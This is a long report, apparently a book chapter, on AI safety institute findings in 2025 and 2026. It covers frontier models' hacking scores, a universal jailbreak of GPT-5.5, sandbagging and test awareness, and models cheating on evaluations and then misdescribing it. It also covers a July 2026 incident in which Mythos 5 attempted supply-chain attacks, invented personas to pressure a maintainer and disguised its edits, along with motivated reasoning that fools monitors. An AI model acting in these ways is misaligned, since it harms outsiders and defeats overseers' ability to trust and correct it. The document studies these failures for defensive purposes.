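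Of the chapters on these three risks, this is the only one with a chart from an institute. The chart shows UK AISI's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o on the skills a model would need to replicate itself. Both models did well at obtaining computing power, but their results on other tasks varied more. The authors concluded that models couldn't reliably complete key steps, such as passing identity checks. By the time the edition came out, both models were old, and UK AISI had published more recent results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

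The International AI Safety Report's statements changed most in confidence on whether models can tell that they are being tested. In October 2025, the report said that "a small number of studies" had documented this. By February 2026, it said that models regularly recognised tests. This matters for the institutes' own work because a model that behaves differently under test could hide a dangerous ability or tendency until after its release. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of ability after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions.

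The companies regained control after the break-ins of summer 2026, so the break-ins were not a loss of control in this sense. But agents had now evaded restrictions outside an experiment designed to make them do so, which weakens the objection that the evidence comes only from artificial situations.

### The note on o3 and the race to keep up

Writing on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI published early test results for o3, which it had not yet released. o3 scored far higher than earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. In a note under his own name at the front of the edition, Bengio wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach.

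Much of the improvement came from giving the model more computing power to work on each problem. This makes a model more expensive to run, but DeepSeek's R1 showed that developers were bringing the cost down. Bengio concluded that progress might stay fast or even speed up, and he asked readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the risk assessments were written. He had no information to confirm or rule out major new risks. The scores came from tests of ability, and nobody outside the company could yet see how the model performed in real use.

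The key updates were introduced because the annual report couldn't keep up with the field, as Bengio and the lead writers argued in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The updates were shorter and quicker to produce, but they also fell behind, though by less. The October 2025 update reported that the best models solved over 60% of a set of real programming problems. By the time it was published, the figure was over 70%, according to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

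The report's conclusions about what models could not yet do became outdated fastest, while its statements about uncertainty held up longer. For example, at the end of 2026 still nobody could say with confidence how much AI raised the risk of a biological attack. The limits on models' abilities described in the February 2026 edition are now best treated as out of date, but its accounts of what researchers don't know are mostly still useful.

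### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice governments face between acting early on AI risks and waiting for conclusive evidence. Models improve within months, but evidence about their risks takes longer to collect, and major laws usually take years. Early rules may not work or may do harm, and they can be hard to remove, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks.

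The International AI Safety Report identifies two main problems. Scientists can't reliably predict or explain what a model will do, and developers know things about their models that outsiders don't. Competition makes both problems worse, because a company that delays a release to run more tests may lose customers to a less careful one.

The dilemma is less severe for measures that are easy to reverse. When Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards in 2025 without definitive evidence, the likely downside was that their models would refuse some legitimate questions about biology. If later tests had shown the models to be harmless, the companies could have relaxed the safeguards. A law or an international agreement is harder to undo, so it makes sense to ask for stronger evidence first. The International AI Safety Report states the dilemma in general terms and doesn't rank measures by how easy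 they are to reverse, which would have amounted to a policy recommendation.

The institutes should be able to reduce the second cause, since they see models before release and have no product to sell. But the International AI Safety Report relies on published evidence, so its conclusions can't draw on anything UK AISI keeps private, even though UK AISI staff help produce the report. The report lists withheld results among the reasons the evidence on biological and chemical weapons is hard to interpret.

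A separate UN scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, raised the same problem in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. That version leaves out the danger of acting too early, so it is closer to an argument for action than to the dilemma Bengio and his colleagues described in February.

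### Does consensus say too little?

A report that a hundred experts can accept may not tell a minister much. In the interim report, for example, Bengio wrote that some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely, which is consistent with almost any future. The 2026 chapter on loss of control has a similar weakness, since it doesn't indicate how many experts hold each view or how likely they think the worst outcomes are.

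The National Cyber Security Centre made a more precise forecast, with a probability and a date, so anyone can check in 2027 whether it was right. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report adds forecasts and scenarios for how capable AI might become, but it doesn't give the probability of an attack or a loss of control.

The main reply is that the series is meant to build broad agreement. Bengio described its goal as a shared understanding of AI's abilities and risks, and its panel includes nominees from China, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the UK. If the report took a position on whether AI might destroy humanity, it would probably lose some of that support. Agreement also gives more weight to the findings the report states firmly. A government that distrusts AI companies or safety campaigners will find it harder to dismiss the finding that testing before release has become less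 reliable if its own nominee reviewed the text.

This reply is persuasive for facts but less so for judgements about risk, where a list of opinions can't replace an estimate. Each edition also carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. The interim report had a "Differing views" page near the end, but neither full edition has one.

Bengio is much blunter when he speaks only for himself. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), he called uncontrolled AI an "unprecedented threat" and said the leading companies had "no convincing technical solutions" to the risks they admit. The summer's break-ins explain some of the difference in tone, but the February edition already included a milder version of his second point, that no combination of safeguards was perfectly reliable.

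## 2026: the UK's cyber results for named models

In March 2026, three months after publishing a Trends Report whose charts named no models, UK AISI reported how seven language models had performed on two cyber ranges it had built. Evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed in the spring, each within about two weeks of the model's announcement. UK AISI's joint reports of 2024 had also named their models, and the one on o1 had come out just as quickly, but UK AISI was now publishing alone and mostly about hacking.

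### Two simulated networks

Most of the published range results come from The Last Ones, which imitates a company network of about 20 computers in four separate sections. The model starts inside the network without login details. It has to find weaknesses, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. UK AISI divides this route into 32 steps and scores each attempt by the number of steps the model completes.

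Counting steps lets the institute compare models that never finish, but the steps aren't equally hard, so a model that averages 22 steps isn't necessarily twice as good as one that averages 11. In a later test, for example, UK AISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

The second range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer system that runs machinery.

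On both ranges, recent models get up to 100 million tokens per attempt. UK AISI also gave the models internet access and ran them without the developers' filters against hacking, which is standard in its cyber tests. It did this to measure the most the models could do, so the tested setup differs from what ordinary customers get.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave only a small group access to it. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to complete The Last Ones, finishing all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The seven incomplete attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was an unreliable attacker, but an intruder could try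 again as long as the failures didn't alert anyone.

It succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The figure averages five attempts with up to 50 million tokens each. Some successes may have relied on shortcuts, since UK AISI later found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

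*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by UK AISI in May 2026, reports that a newer version of the same model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise on The Last Ones could easily be chance, because two equally good versions that each complete it a little under half the time would differ by at least three completions in about a quarter of comparisons of ten attempts each. Cooling Tower is better evidence of an improvement, since no model had completed it before. UK AISI pointed out that later versions of a model, not just new models, can change estimates of what the frontier can do. A score therefore applies only to the version tested, which the model's name alone doesn't identify.

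### GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and made it generally available. UK AISI tested it on 95 capture-the-flag tasks, the hardest of which it had built with two security companies, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular. They include writing attacks on memory faults, breaking encryption and unpacking disguised malware. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives these average success rates at expert level:

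- GPT-5.5: 71.4%
- Mythos Preview: 68.6%
- GPT-5.4: 52.4%
- Claude Opus 4.7: 48.6%

GPT-5.5 also succeeded 99% of the time at practitioner level, and leading models had been solving all the basic tasks since at least February.

The number of expert tasks isn't stated, but the error margins in OpenAI's system card are consistent with 21 tasks. With five attempts at each task, GPT-5.5 would have succeeded on 75 of 105 attempts and Mythos Preview on 72, which is effectively a tie. The gap between these two and the older models is much larger.

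GPT-5.5's own scores varied from one publication to the next:

| Where the result appeared | Expert-level tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, April | 66.7% | 1 of 10 |
| UK AISI's evaluation, spring | 71.4% | 2 of 10 |
| UK AISI's post on doubling times, May | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, July | 85.0% | 2 of 10 |

Neither organisation explained the differences. One success in ten attempts is statistically hard to distinguish from three, so the range results don't contradict each other. The jump to 85% is too large to ignore, and 85% isn't a possible score on 105 attempts, so UK AISI had probably changed the tasks or the number of attempts by July. Mythos Preview's expert score had also fallen, from 73% in April to 68.6% a few weeks later.

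Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 in CAISI's results on ExploitBench, the browser-attack benchmark. CAISI had also tested GPT-5.5 before its release. According to OpenAI, CAISI's specialists saw only a marginal increase in ability over GPT-5.3-Codex when they probed the model by hand. The UK result suggests a larger improvement, since GPT-5.3-Codex never completed The Last Ones. The results may differ because GPT-5.5 had improved more at keeping a long attack going by itself than at helping a specialist with the individual steps.

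UK AISI also attacked OpenAI's safeguards against customers using the model for hacking. After six hours of expert work, it found a universal jailbreak that got forbidden answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long exchanges where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the version it gave UK AISI had a configuration fault, so the institute couldn't verify whether the final set-up worked. OpenAI reported that in separate tests by outside specialists, the final set-up blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks they had found. This is some reassurance, but it doesn't replace repeating UK AISI's successful attack on the final set-up.

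Commentators noticed that Anthropic had restricted its model while OpenAI sold one that was about as capable. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, noted that GPT-5.5 was generally available. The Decoder wrote that the results suggested Anthropic could have skipped its extra caution. The public sale of a comparable model does reduce the benefit of restricting Mythos Preview, but The Decoder's conclusion doesn't follow, because UK AISI's results don't show that selling GPT-5.5 to the public was safe. The six-hour jailbreak is a reason to doubt that it was.

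### Later models

OpenAI published UK AISI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, in the model's system card. Sol scored 95% on expert-level tasks and completed The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts. By then, UK AISI had added a third range, Doing Life, which has 23 steps. It is about as difficult as The Last Ones overall but has some defences, such as antivirus software on every machine. Sol didn't complete it but reached step 21 in three of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 reached that step once.

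No model had completed The Last Ones before April. By late July, UK AISI and CAISI counted four released closed models that had completed it, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 had done so once.

UK AISI's list of posts contains no similar evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model. Its September post on that model is about unsanctioned actions. The best outside evidence on Astra's abilities is *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, the company that helped build the UK's tasks. It reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

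### Why the doubling time fell from eight months to 4.7

In the May post, UK AISI also revised its estimate of how fast models' hacking ability was growing. As in the Trends Report, it measured this by what it calls a "time horizon", the length of task a model could complete, but it now focused on tasks that models complete 80% of the time rather than half the time. It had timed experts on more than a third of its capture-the-flag tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

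UK AISI runs a model on all the tasks, measures how its success rate changes with task length, and estimates the length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the estimate was 16 minutes. The institute does this for each model that led the field when it came out, and fits an exponential curve to the results. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. Its February 2026 estimate, published in May, was 4.7 months.

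The new figure seems to reflect both newer models and a different starting point. The Trends Report traced progress from early 2023, whereas the 4.7-month doubling time covers the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. If progress sped up then, including the slower early years gives a longer doubling time. UK AISI didn't publish how much of the change came from the choice of period.

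Over two years, doubling every eight months multiplies the horizon by 8 (2^(24/8)), while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by about 34 (2^(24/4.7)). A developer that started with a 16-minute horizon would then have a model that could manage tasks of about two hours at the slower rate, or nine hours at the faster one. These figures illustrate the two rates and are not a forecast, and UK AISI warned against treating its curve as a law.

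The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months is fairly stable. Leaving out any single model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, though even that range implies anywhere from 28-fold to 58-fold growth over two years. UK AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's tests on software tasks, which gives some independent support.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out after the February estimate and did much better than the curve predicted. UK AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six took a human eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. To find a model's limit, testers need tasks that it fails, and UK AISI had hardly any long ones left.

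Length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once UK AISI removed the token limit. Yet it failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert-level tasks, and most of those failures must have been on shorter tasks.

### What larger token budgets do to the scores

The May estimate used a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task so that old and new models could be compared. UK AISI already knew that this limit held back the newest models. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, UK AISI and Irregular had each tested models with much higher token limits than usual, up to 50 million in the UK tests. The scaffold condensed the record of earlier work so that the model could keep going. Each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by roughly the same amount.

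In July, UK AISI extended the work to other subjects. Raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens improved results by about 25% on public software benchmarks, but extra tokens beyond the usual limit made no difference on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. According to UK AISI, more computing helps most when an agent can check its own work. Running a program or trying an attack shows whether it worked, so the agent can try something else, but answering a medical question gives no such feedback.

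Tasks that would take a person longer also require more tokens. A one-minute task takes thousands, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work would take billions, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

The token limit also affects the trend. For models from the past year, UK AISI found that the curve was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A curve that much steeper would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months (4.7 ÷ 1.6). The 2.9-month figure is only an illustration, because UK AISI did not publish it and its July comparison covers a different period from the May estimate.

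The best models' estimated horizon of 14 hours at 50 million tokens is also rough. The longest task in the suite in May was 12 hours long, and UK AISI wrote at the time that horizons were impossible to calculate without the 2.5-million-token limit.

Any earlier score is therefore a lower bound if the model was still improving when it ran out of tokens. Recent scores would probably rise the most with a higher limit. Comparisons under equal limits are more reliable than the scores themselves, but a low limit can still make a new model's lead over an old one look too small. UK AISI had matched GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models on short hacking tasks, and those matches stayed the same when it checked them at 50 million tokens.

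An attacker could realistically afford large token budgets. An attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost UK AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60, and a full 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. At that price, a model that succeeded in three of ten attempts would cost about $280 per completed attack, far less than 20 hours of an expert's time.

### How far the results apply to real attacks

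UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The institute reached similar conclusions about GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The weaknesses in the cyber ranges, such as out-of-date software, careless settings and reused passwords, are common in real companies, so the results are probably a fair guide to how the models would perform against badly run networks.

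These results are a poor guide to how models would perform against well-run networks. No security staff monitor The Last Ones, it has no defensive software, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. Its designers also made sure that a route to the database existed. A model that tries one noisy attack after another may do well under these conditions but be caught at once on a bank's network.

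Irregular's results suggest that this gap matters. GPT-5.5 averaged 54% on its "evasion" tasks and GPT-6 Astra averaged 52%, so these figures show no improvement in evasion. Over the same period, average success in its simulated network attacks rose from 98% to 100%.

The ranges also contain only weaknesses that their designers put there. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 197 challenges that required finding unknown flaws in current commercial products. Sol solved 19, including some that involved serious flaws in widely used systems, but none of the nine hardest. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol worked for days on well-protected software such as browsers without producing a complete attack. These tests are closer than the ranges to what a skilled attacker would do, and they show that Sol can be dangerous but can't generally break into hardened targets.

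UK AISI planned to build ranges with active monitoring and a live response to intrusions, and Doing Life was a first step toward this. The institute has not yet published a result for a named model against active defenders.

### How government and industry used the results

After the Mythos Preview test, UK AISI advised businesses to take conventional precautions by installing security updates, controlling who has access, configuring systems properly and keeping logs. These measures remove the weaknesses that the models had been able to exploit. UK AISI also referred businesses to Cyber Essentials, a scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency. The NCSC published advice on using AI to find vulnerabilities, and Digital Watch reported that the government was preparing for a "vulnerability patch wave", in which organisations would have to fix many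 newly discovered flaws at once.

UK AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers used frontier models defensively, to search its own cloud systems for faulty settings.

OpenAI used the UK findings to strengthen GPT-5.5's safeguards. It also restricted some of the model's most powerful uses, such as large-scale searches for vulnerabilities, to customers whose identity it had verified. Microsoft signed an agreement with UK AISI in May to work on testing dangerous abilities and safeguards.

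Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times story relayed in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The decision came weeks after the institute had reported unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 during its cyber tests. Only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, but the same had been true of Mythos 5, which UK AISI had tested. Neither side explained what had changed. The Cabinet Office said that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic.

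## 2025 and 2026: the UK's findings on how models behave

A cyber score shows what a model can do when told to attack, but not its propensity, meaning what it tends to do unasked. A model that attacks strangers to finish an ordinary job is a danger even to well-meaning users. Propensity is harder to test than capability, because testers have to give the model a chance to misbehave without hinting that it should, and a model that detects the test may behave differently.

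The institutes' 2024 reports on named models covered abilities and safeguards. UK AISI published its first post on how named models tend to behave, *Investigating models for misalignment*, on 26 November 2025. Misalignment here means a tendency to act against the intentions of the people who build or use a model. The post covers Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5.

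### Would a model sabotage safety research?

In April 2026, UK AISI published tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. A badly aligned model could do a lot of damage by quietly spoiling the work meant to detect its faults. Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* lists the four models as Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, a preview of Opus 4.7, and Mythos Preview.

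The models worked inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on scenarios run with Petri. Petri is an open-source tool in which a second language model, the auditor, simulates the environment of the model being tested. In the first kind of test, testers gave the model a safety research task and a credible opportunity to undermine it unnoticed. In the second, they gave it a record of work in which the sabotage had already begun and checked whether the model continued it. The second test can catch a model that goes along with sabotage it would never have started itself.

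No model sabotaged the research unprompted, but rare misbehaviour is still possible. In a hypothetical test of 300 runs, finding no cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, and a company may run an agent many thousands of times.

The result would also mean less if the models knew they were being watched. In another experiment that month, UK AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can do this can probably also tell when it is being tested.

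### Cheating on cyber tasks

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from 21 July 2026, covers how models behaved during ordinary tests of ability. UK AISI defines cheating as taking an action outside the task's scope or against its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut the task wasn't meant to allow. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

A language model read the full record of each attempt and flagged the cheating. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and checked it against cases they had found by hand. It can still miss some, so UK AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. All five models tried to cheat. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs per model:

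| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is about three standard errors if every run is treated as independent. But the 475 runs may have been five attempts at each of 95 tasks, the number UK AISI used for GPT-5.5 in the spring. If so, and if most of the cheating occurred on a few tasks, the uncertainty is larger. UK AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and its rate of cheating, and concluded that the details of a model's training matter a great deal.

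Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked machines that weren't the target, or probed the testing software in case it leaked the answer. In one test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into UK AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

Asking the models afterwards did not reliably catch them, because they didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often acknowledged the action but said it was allowed, which UK AISI thought might be a genuine misunderstanding of the rules. Constantin's summary, that most models "would not admit" to doing anything wrong, leaves out that possibility.

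The models' written reasoning was not a much better guide. Many models didn't mention the cheating there, and Opus 4.7, which sets its own amount of reasoning, rarely wrote any before the action in question. Sometimes a model's reasoning discussed whether a step would be cheating, and the model then took the step anyway.

The rates in the table count attempts to cheat, many of which fail, so they don't measure how far cheating inflates capability scores. UK AISI also wrote that staff read transcripts by hand for all its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has raised them. This makes the spring's cyber scores more trustworthy, though the check depends on staff noticing every shortcut. It also takes time that testers may not have before a release. Cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

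### The incident of July 2026

A week after UK AISI published the cheating study, its own tests had a much more serious failure. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

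UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, confirms the figures that the press repeated. The institute had been comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Staff counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
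| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, the Mythos 5 agent tried to plant malicious code in software that its target relied on (a supply-chain attack). It invented several people to press the software's maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. The agent also tried to get other people, and their AI coding assistants, to run harmful code.

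UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it acknowledged that some actions had limited effects. It also wrote that several cases had come close to causing harm, and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. The ten runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. Nine in 43 is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would start actions like these from scratch.

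As usual in its cyber tests, the institute had switched off the developers' filters and given the agents internet access, so they didn't escape from anything. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its intended scope.

These choices made the incident possible, but they don't fully explain it. Some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, while the other five models showed no such behavior in 44 runs. UK AISI didn't name those five models, and some may have been too weak to try.

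UK AISI had some warning, because the cheating study had described a model contacting an internet service when its task was impossible. Open internet access and a task that looked impossible were both present again in July. The institute wrote that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough.

According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), a second independent tester disclosed similar cases on the same day. Out-Law, a news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, reported that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. That theory doesn't fit UK AISI's case well, because the institute has no model to sell and had to admit weaknesses in its own monitoring.

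### The pause and the changes to testing

On the day of the alert, UK AISI stopped all related evaluations and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. In August it promised narrower internet access, monitoring that could block an action during a test, and checks that tasks could be solved by the intended route. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, similarly warned that detecting an incident after the fact would not be enough, as Muncaster reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026).

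On 1 October the institute published an update on its security changes and remaining work. Later that month, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) noted that open internet access was no longer standard in UK AISI's cyber tests. The change makes the tests safer but slightly less realistic, since a human attacker would have internet access. Scores from the new set-up may not be strictly comparable with those from the spring.

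### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for similar behaviour before the model's public release, this time without giving it access to real systems. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (UK AISI, 28 September 2026) summarises the results. The technical report is *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026).

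The testers had a language model write 100 scenarios, each a hard hacking exercise with a stated target. Most began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Agents on long jobs often work from such summaries because the full record grows too long for the model to read. In the scenarios, internet access appeared to have been switched on by accident. Whenever Astra ran a command, Claude Opus 5 generated a realistic simulated result. The testers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, with OpenAI's hacking filters off.

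Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside open-source project in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6% and GPT-5.5 in none, though Souly and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. They consider these figures lower bounds because some runs ended while the model was stuck on an earlier step.

Astra's lead over Sol isn't due to chance. Even if the five runs of a scenario always ended the same way, and so counted as one observation, the standard error on Astra's 29% would be less than five percentage points. A later round of the same test gave 32% for Astra and 7% for Sol, well within that margin.

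The rates depend far more on the scenarios. Souly and colleagues asked for situations likely to provoke this behaviour, so the 29% rate doesn't measure how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use. They believe OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked much of what they saw.

Astra also attempted the full attack far less often when the user's message included one extra sentence about scope. In the ten scenarios where it had behaved worst in early testing, it attempted the attack in 26 of 50 runs, compared with 4 of 49 when the message also said "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope". Much of the behaviour therefore came from loosely worded limits, which testers can easily fix. The four remaining cases are more worrying because the added sentence left little ambiguity about the limits.

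In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked the operator for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received the same automatic reply, which told it to continue using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after writing in its reasoning that the message was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Asking is arguably a good habit, but it offers no protection if the model accepts a meaningless answer as permission.

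OpenAI, by contrast, concluded that Astra is less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings may be right, because a model can improve on average and still get worse in one dangerous situation. UK AISI studied one kind of attack in scenarios designed to bring it out, while OpenAI described an average over its own evaluations.

### Why did Mythos 5 attack?

In October, UK AISI (2026) published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, an inquiry into the July incident. The institute described the inquiry as an addition to its work on security, since a test environment should prevent harm however a model behaves. Anthropic published its own analysis the same day, and the two organisations shared findings. UK AISI was also giving METR access to the transcripts for an independent review.

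During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, the main failure was a factual mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation by changing what the model knew.

The researchers summarized the record of the attack up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its code. They removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The model then continued its task in a simulation. In separate runs, the researchers asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person and whether the attack was in scope.

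With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it continued attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The test was somewhat artificial because that instruction was in the model's working summary, whereas real limits usually come from the user or operator.

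Honest confusion doesn't explain this pattern well, because the model gave the right answer when asked and then acted as if it were false. Five of the other six models in the main comparison showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, while the sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack. The result depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

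Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 invalid arguments of this kind, all supporting the conclusion that let the model carry on. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested, including less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability is an unlikely cause.

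The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching conclusions that let it finish the task, whether or not the evidence supported them. The one-sided errors are good evidence for the pattern, but the researchers acknowledge that their explanation is more speculative because they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

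Reasoning of this kind also makes a model harder to supervise, because a monitor that reads it will find a harmless explanation. Anthropic had concluded the same about one of its own incidents, in which its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour. UK AISI had published a report in May 2026 on how AI systems may become harder to monitor.

### Eight models in the same test

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran the simulated test from the Astra report on eight models. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it did not.

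| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

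Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met obstacles or expected to meet them, so a more capable model with the same propensity might have carried out the attack. The rise from GPT-5.5 to Sol and Astra could therefore partly reflect greater ability, even though the test is meant to measure propensity. Opus 4.8's score is probably also too low, because its long reasoning exceeded the available space in 153 of 200 runs.

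Opus 5 simulated the environment for all eight models and classified their behaviour, including its own. This may have biased the results in favour of Anthropic's models, but such a bias can't explain why Mythos 5 came out worst.

### How far simulated behaviour predicts real behaviour

A simulation can make a model look worse than it is if the model attacks only because it treats the victims as fictional, or better than it is if the model holds back because it treats the scenario as a possible alignment test.

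The first problem mainly affects Astra. In 89% of runs, it stated that the results of its commands were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol and less than 10% for the others. It was often right, since the simulation did contain errors. But it also found errors that weren't there, as when it counted 63 characters in a 64-character string and took this as a sign of forgery. Souly and colleagues think awareness of the simulation may have driven some of its attacks, but they couldn't say how many. They add that the attacks were out of scope whether or not the victims were real.

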